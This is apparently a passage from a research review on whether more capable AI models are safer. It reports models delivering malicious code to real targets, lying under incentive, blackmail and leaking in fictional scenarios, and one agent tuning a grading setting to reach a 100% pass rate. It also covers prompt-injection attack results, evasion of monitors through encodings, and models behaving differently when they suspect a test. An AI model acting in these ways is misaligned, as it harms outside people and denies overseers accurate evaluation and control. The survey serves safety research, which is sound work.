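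The evidence for motivated reasoning is indirect because it comes from the model's answers and chain of thought, which may not reflect what drives its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model complete tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound, much as flawed graders can reward cheating. They had no access to the training data that could confirm this. A further test would be to ask the model whether the target is real, keep its answer in context, and then let it act. If the attacks stopped, that would suggest the model had mainly failed to use what it knew.

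### Newer models and suspicion of a test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons the models gave for not trying.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
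|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

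Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked the real project, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. The measured attack rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Opus 5.5 also never continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, although Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 sometimes did. The measured improvement varies by test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a separate Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

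The models also differed in the earlier stages of an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues divided attacks in the simulated challenges into five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. All eight models often investigated such a target, and all except Opus 5.5 went on to develop and test an attack at least once.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' behavior in the cyber tests, while AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognized they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of the simulated challenges, and later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues read some of the replays and thought this suspicion might partly explain why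 Opus 5.5 held back.

A model that correctly recognizes a test understands its situation better, but its good behavior is then harder to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 2%, the same as for a model that misbehaves 2% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. If the first model suspected a test in only 1% of similar situations in real use, it would misbehave about half the time.

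Looking only at the runs without any suspicion would help, but in this example only 12 of 300 runs would remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 12, its true rate of misbehavior could be above 20%. A model may also suspect a test without writing this down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the challenges were for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The question itself may have given the models the idea.

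Suspecting that nothing is real can also make an agent behave worse in a test than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely for that reason, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, though the attacks still broke the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior on these grounds, because Mythos 5 also reasoned that its targets were simulated when it attacked a real maintainer.

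## Correlations between capability and safety across models

The replays of the July incident compared ten models in one situation. Studies of dozens of models on many tests can show whether more capable models are generally safer. These studies are only indirect evidence about world modeling, because capability also includes skills such as algebra. Still, a model that knows more should at least make fewer mistakes out of ignorance.

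### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether popular safety benchmarks really measure safety or just general capability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which covered mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, among other subjects. After putting the tests on a common scale, they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most. Model i's capability score is

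cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is its score on test j, in standard deviations above or below the average, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. If there were only two tests, and models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, while a model one above on the first and one below on the second would score zero. In the real data, this single number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. For 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into an assistant, it captured 78%.

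The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks scored so that higher means safer. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near 0.68 follows capability about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treat values below 0.40 as low. The table gives results for chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

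| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Judging everyday moral questions | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE | 0.82, 0.66 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
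| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability. A developer can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. The WMDP figures, at the other end of the table, are negative almost by definition, because a model scores as less safe the more dangerous knowledge it has, and more capable models have more. WMDP measures what a malicious user might get from a model rather than how the model behaves.

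The choice of metric can also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, can be written as the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always 100% confident gets a better score, 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

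### Whether a gain from capability counts

When a benchmark measures harm, a safety gain that comes from capability is still a safety gain. A car that crashes less because it predicts better is safer, whether or not anyone calls the improvement safety research. *Safetywashing* is largely consistent with this, since Ren and colleagues expect safety properties tied to capability to improve as models do. They mainly object to crediting safety research for those gains, and they want researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway.

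But several of the benchmarks on which more capable models score higher test knowledge, and a model can answer moral questions correctly and still behave badly. Total harm can also grow while individual safety properties improve. Ren and colleagues point to the greater potential for misuse, and wider use can also increase harm. If a stronger agent makes half as many mistakes per task but people give it five times as many tasks, it makes two and a half times as many mistakes in total.

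### Knowing the truth and telling it

A model may give a false answer because it is mistaken or because it is lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model an incentive to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Several neutral questions about the same fact establish what the model believes. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout counts as inaccurate but honest, while one that contradicts its neutral answer when given the incentive counts as lying.

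Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty across 27 models. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 84% of the time, which suggests that the benchmark mostly detects lies rather than mistakes.

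The −0.60 correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty, because MASK doesn't count a response as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of examples and a large one in 90%, and each lies in 40% of those cases. The small model then lies in 20% of all examples and the large one in 36%, although they are equally honest about what they believe.

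The evidence that a model's priorities affect its honesty is more direct. Models that preferred honest outcomes more strongly when asked to choose between described outcomes also lied less. A system prompt asking for honest answers raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8% without giving them new facts about the world.

More capable models tend to be better at recognizing danger, much as they tend to be more factually accurate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked models to judge whether recorded agent runs were unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe runs correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for accuracy on safe runs alone, so the more capable models were mainly better at spotting the unsafe ones.

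### Resisting manipulation

Davies (2025) recalls in *State of Jailbreaks* that researchers used to think models might resist manipulation when they became smart enough to understand the situation. Two large competitions tested this idea.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a test in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They tried to make agents break their rules, either by asking directly or through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. More than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust to these attacks, but there were many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed greatly in robustness. Longer reasoning barely improved o3-mini's robustness.

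AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found, using data from that competition, that scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

The second competition gave almost the same correlation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attacks on 13 models and a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and the share of attacks that succeeded. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability might help considerably or hurt a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, though, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3%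 of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus.

AISI attributes robustness mostly to the effort that developers put into defenses. In its tests of two systems released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. Capability can even help an attacker, who can get past a weaker monitoring system by writing in an encoding that the model can read but the monitor can't.

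Ordinary tasks can also contain misleading instructions. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that run commands on a computer, giving them tasks that contained both necessary and irrelevant instructions. Many agents followed both. GPT-5.5 was the most capable but was comparatively poor at following only the necessary instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 did this almost as well as its capability would suggest.

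### Harm that the agent understands

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among their first 21 models, this rate correlated at −0.44 with a combined MMLU and GPQA score, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models, and it was 0.07 among the 19 new models alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents misuse dangerous tools, also found a weak correlation, about 0.10, between safety and a general measure of model quality.

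Although these correlations are weak, models differ greatly in how often they misbehave. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios, some of which threatened the agent's goals or its continued operation. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found misconduct rates ranging from 22% to 98% across ten model variants. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models deceived less than the standard versions, but they openly broke rules about 80% of the time.

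Comparing large and small models from the same family controls for some of the other differences between models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In one task, a model with 20 billion parameters ran an evaluation script as documented, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. A 120-billion-parameter model from the same family read the script, worked out that one setting controlled the passing grade, and tried different values until the pass rate was 100%. The larger model could cheat because it understood its environment better. In other tasks, the larger model foresaw the harm a shortcut would cause, refused to take it and reported that it had missed the target. The researchers conclude that scale has no fixed effect on safety but strengthens whichever consideration dominates the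 model's plan.

### Harder tasks and failures that look safe

An agent may appear to refrain from harm only because it is too weak to cause it. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 375 harmful tasks that varied in the number of steps and in how well the request hid its purpose. When asked beforehand, the models rated these tasks as more than 99% likely to involve harm. Yet their refusal rates ranged from 16% for Qwen3-32B to 78% for GPT-5.

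Hiding a task's purpose reliably lowered refusal rates, but adding steps did not. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and argue that long tasks exceed the agent's planning ability, and that the resulting failure appears as a refusal.

When the researchers supplied the correct tool for each step, which made planning easier, refusals rose for all eight models. This doesn't fit well with the idea that failed plans had been inflating the refusal rates, because easier planning should then have lowered them. The researchers suggest that the effort of planning weakens safe behavior. A named tool may also make the harm more obvious, and longer tasks may contain more clues to what the user wants.

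There is clearer evidence that agents can score as safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, another test of harmful tasks, measures how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused many of the tasks or been unable to do them.

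However, weak models aren't always harmless. Qwen3-32B carried out 79% of the harmful steps in Ma and colleagues' tasks, more than any other model. The version of the much larger Qwen3-235B trained for extended reasoning refused 27% of the tasks, while the version trained to follow instructions directly refused 74%. These were the two most capable models in the study, so capability can't explain the gap.

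### How the link varies by kind of safety

If better knowledge mainly prevents mistakes, capability should matter more for avoiding mistakes than for honesty, resisting manipulation or refraining from harm that the agent understands. The table shows the main coefficients from 2025 and 2026, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means more capable models were safer. The measure of capability is training computation for MASK, GPQA for prompt injection, MMLU for unsafe runs, and a mix of MMLU and GPQA for the other two.

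| Kind of safety | Measure | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding mistakes | Factual accuracy in MASK | 27 | 0.87 |
| Avoiding mistakes | Telling unsafe agent runs from harmless ones | 20 | 0.71 |
| Honesty | Not lying in MASK | 27 | −0.60 |
| Resisting manipulation | Withstanding prompt injection | 13 | 0.31 |
| Resisting manipulation | Withstanding jailbreaks | 41 | 0.34 |
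| Refraining from understood harm | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | −0.16 |

The correlation between capability and safety is strong for mistakes and weak or negative for everything else, but it doesn't weaken steadily. Honesty has the most negative coefficient, although MASK's scoring may account for part of that. The pattern fits Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes, which better capabilities can fix, and misalignment, which they may not fix.

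Some kinds of mistakes decline only a little as capability increases. Larger models in the DESPITE benchmark planned much better but avoided hidden dangers only slightly more often, and calibration was barely correlated with accuracy. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability seems to have changed over time. It was negative in the 2024 analysis but weakly positive in Wang and colleagues' larger sample, perhaps because developers had by then put more work into defending their strongest models.

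### What the correlations leave open

Developers add safety training as their models grow stronger, which is the main reason it is hard to tell how capability itself affects safety. Suppose each step up in capability alone would raise the success rate of attacks by 2 percentage points, while the added safety training lowers it by 3. More capable models would then look safer in every comparison, even though capability was making them more vulnerable.

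Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so they are not independent observations. Suppose developer A's three models score 50, 55 and 60 on capability and 80, 78 and 76 on safety, while developer B's score 70, 75 and 80 on capability and 94, 92 and 90 on safety. Safety falls as capability rises within each company, but the correlation across all six models is 0.82. In Wang and colleagues' real data, some correlations within developers were positive and some negative, and their average was close to zero. After they adjusted for capability, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance.

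*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where knowledge scores were higher (a correlation of −0.47), as they would if knowledge protected a model, but the correlation was only −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average.

Small samples can also mislead. Among 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between recognizing harmless runs and refusing harmful tasks, though their first seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64.

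Benchmarks also stop being informative when most models reach the top score. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test couldn't rank 11 of its 22 models against each other when it used only one attack template, because all 11 refused every request. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) dropped four of its 56 benchmarks for this reason.

Even a benchmark with plenty of variation may not measure what its name suggests. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property often ranked them differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One reason is that a model can fail a BBQ question because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the property they were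 meant to measure did. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better or worse than it would in real use.

Finally, none of these capability scores measures the world modeling that matters for an agent, which is predicting the effects of its actions. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge from books and exams. A model can know a great deal of chemistry but be poor at predicting what will happen if it deletes a particular file, or the reverse.

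### A comparison that would isolate world modeling

In a better test, researchers would train one copy of a model to predict the results of actions in simulated homes and computer systems, without telling it which outcomes are good. They would give another copy the same amount of training on unrelated material, then give both copies identical safety training.

They would next have to check that only the world model had changed. The first copy should predict consequences better than the second, but both should make the same choices when a prompt states the consequences of every option. The second check is needed because the prediction training might also have altered the model's priorities, and Mythos 5's behavior suggests that beliefs and objectives can be hard to separate.

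Both copies would then act in the same environments. Some tasks would include a danger the agent has to foresee, and others would include one that is stated outright. If better world modeling prevents mistakes, the copy with the better world model should do less harm than the other on tasks with hidden dangers and about the same amount on the rest. Researchers would need to report harm per attempted task and per completed task, because an agent that predicts better will probably also complete more of its plans, including harmful ones.

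Researchers should repeat the comparison with weak and strong safety training, since the crosswalk example shows that the same improvement can help under one set of priorities and hurt under another. Several training runs on models from different developers would show whether the result is specific to one model. The VANGUARD test varied the forecast given to a separate safeguard while keeping the safeguard the same. This design would apply a similar approach to the agent's own world model.
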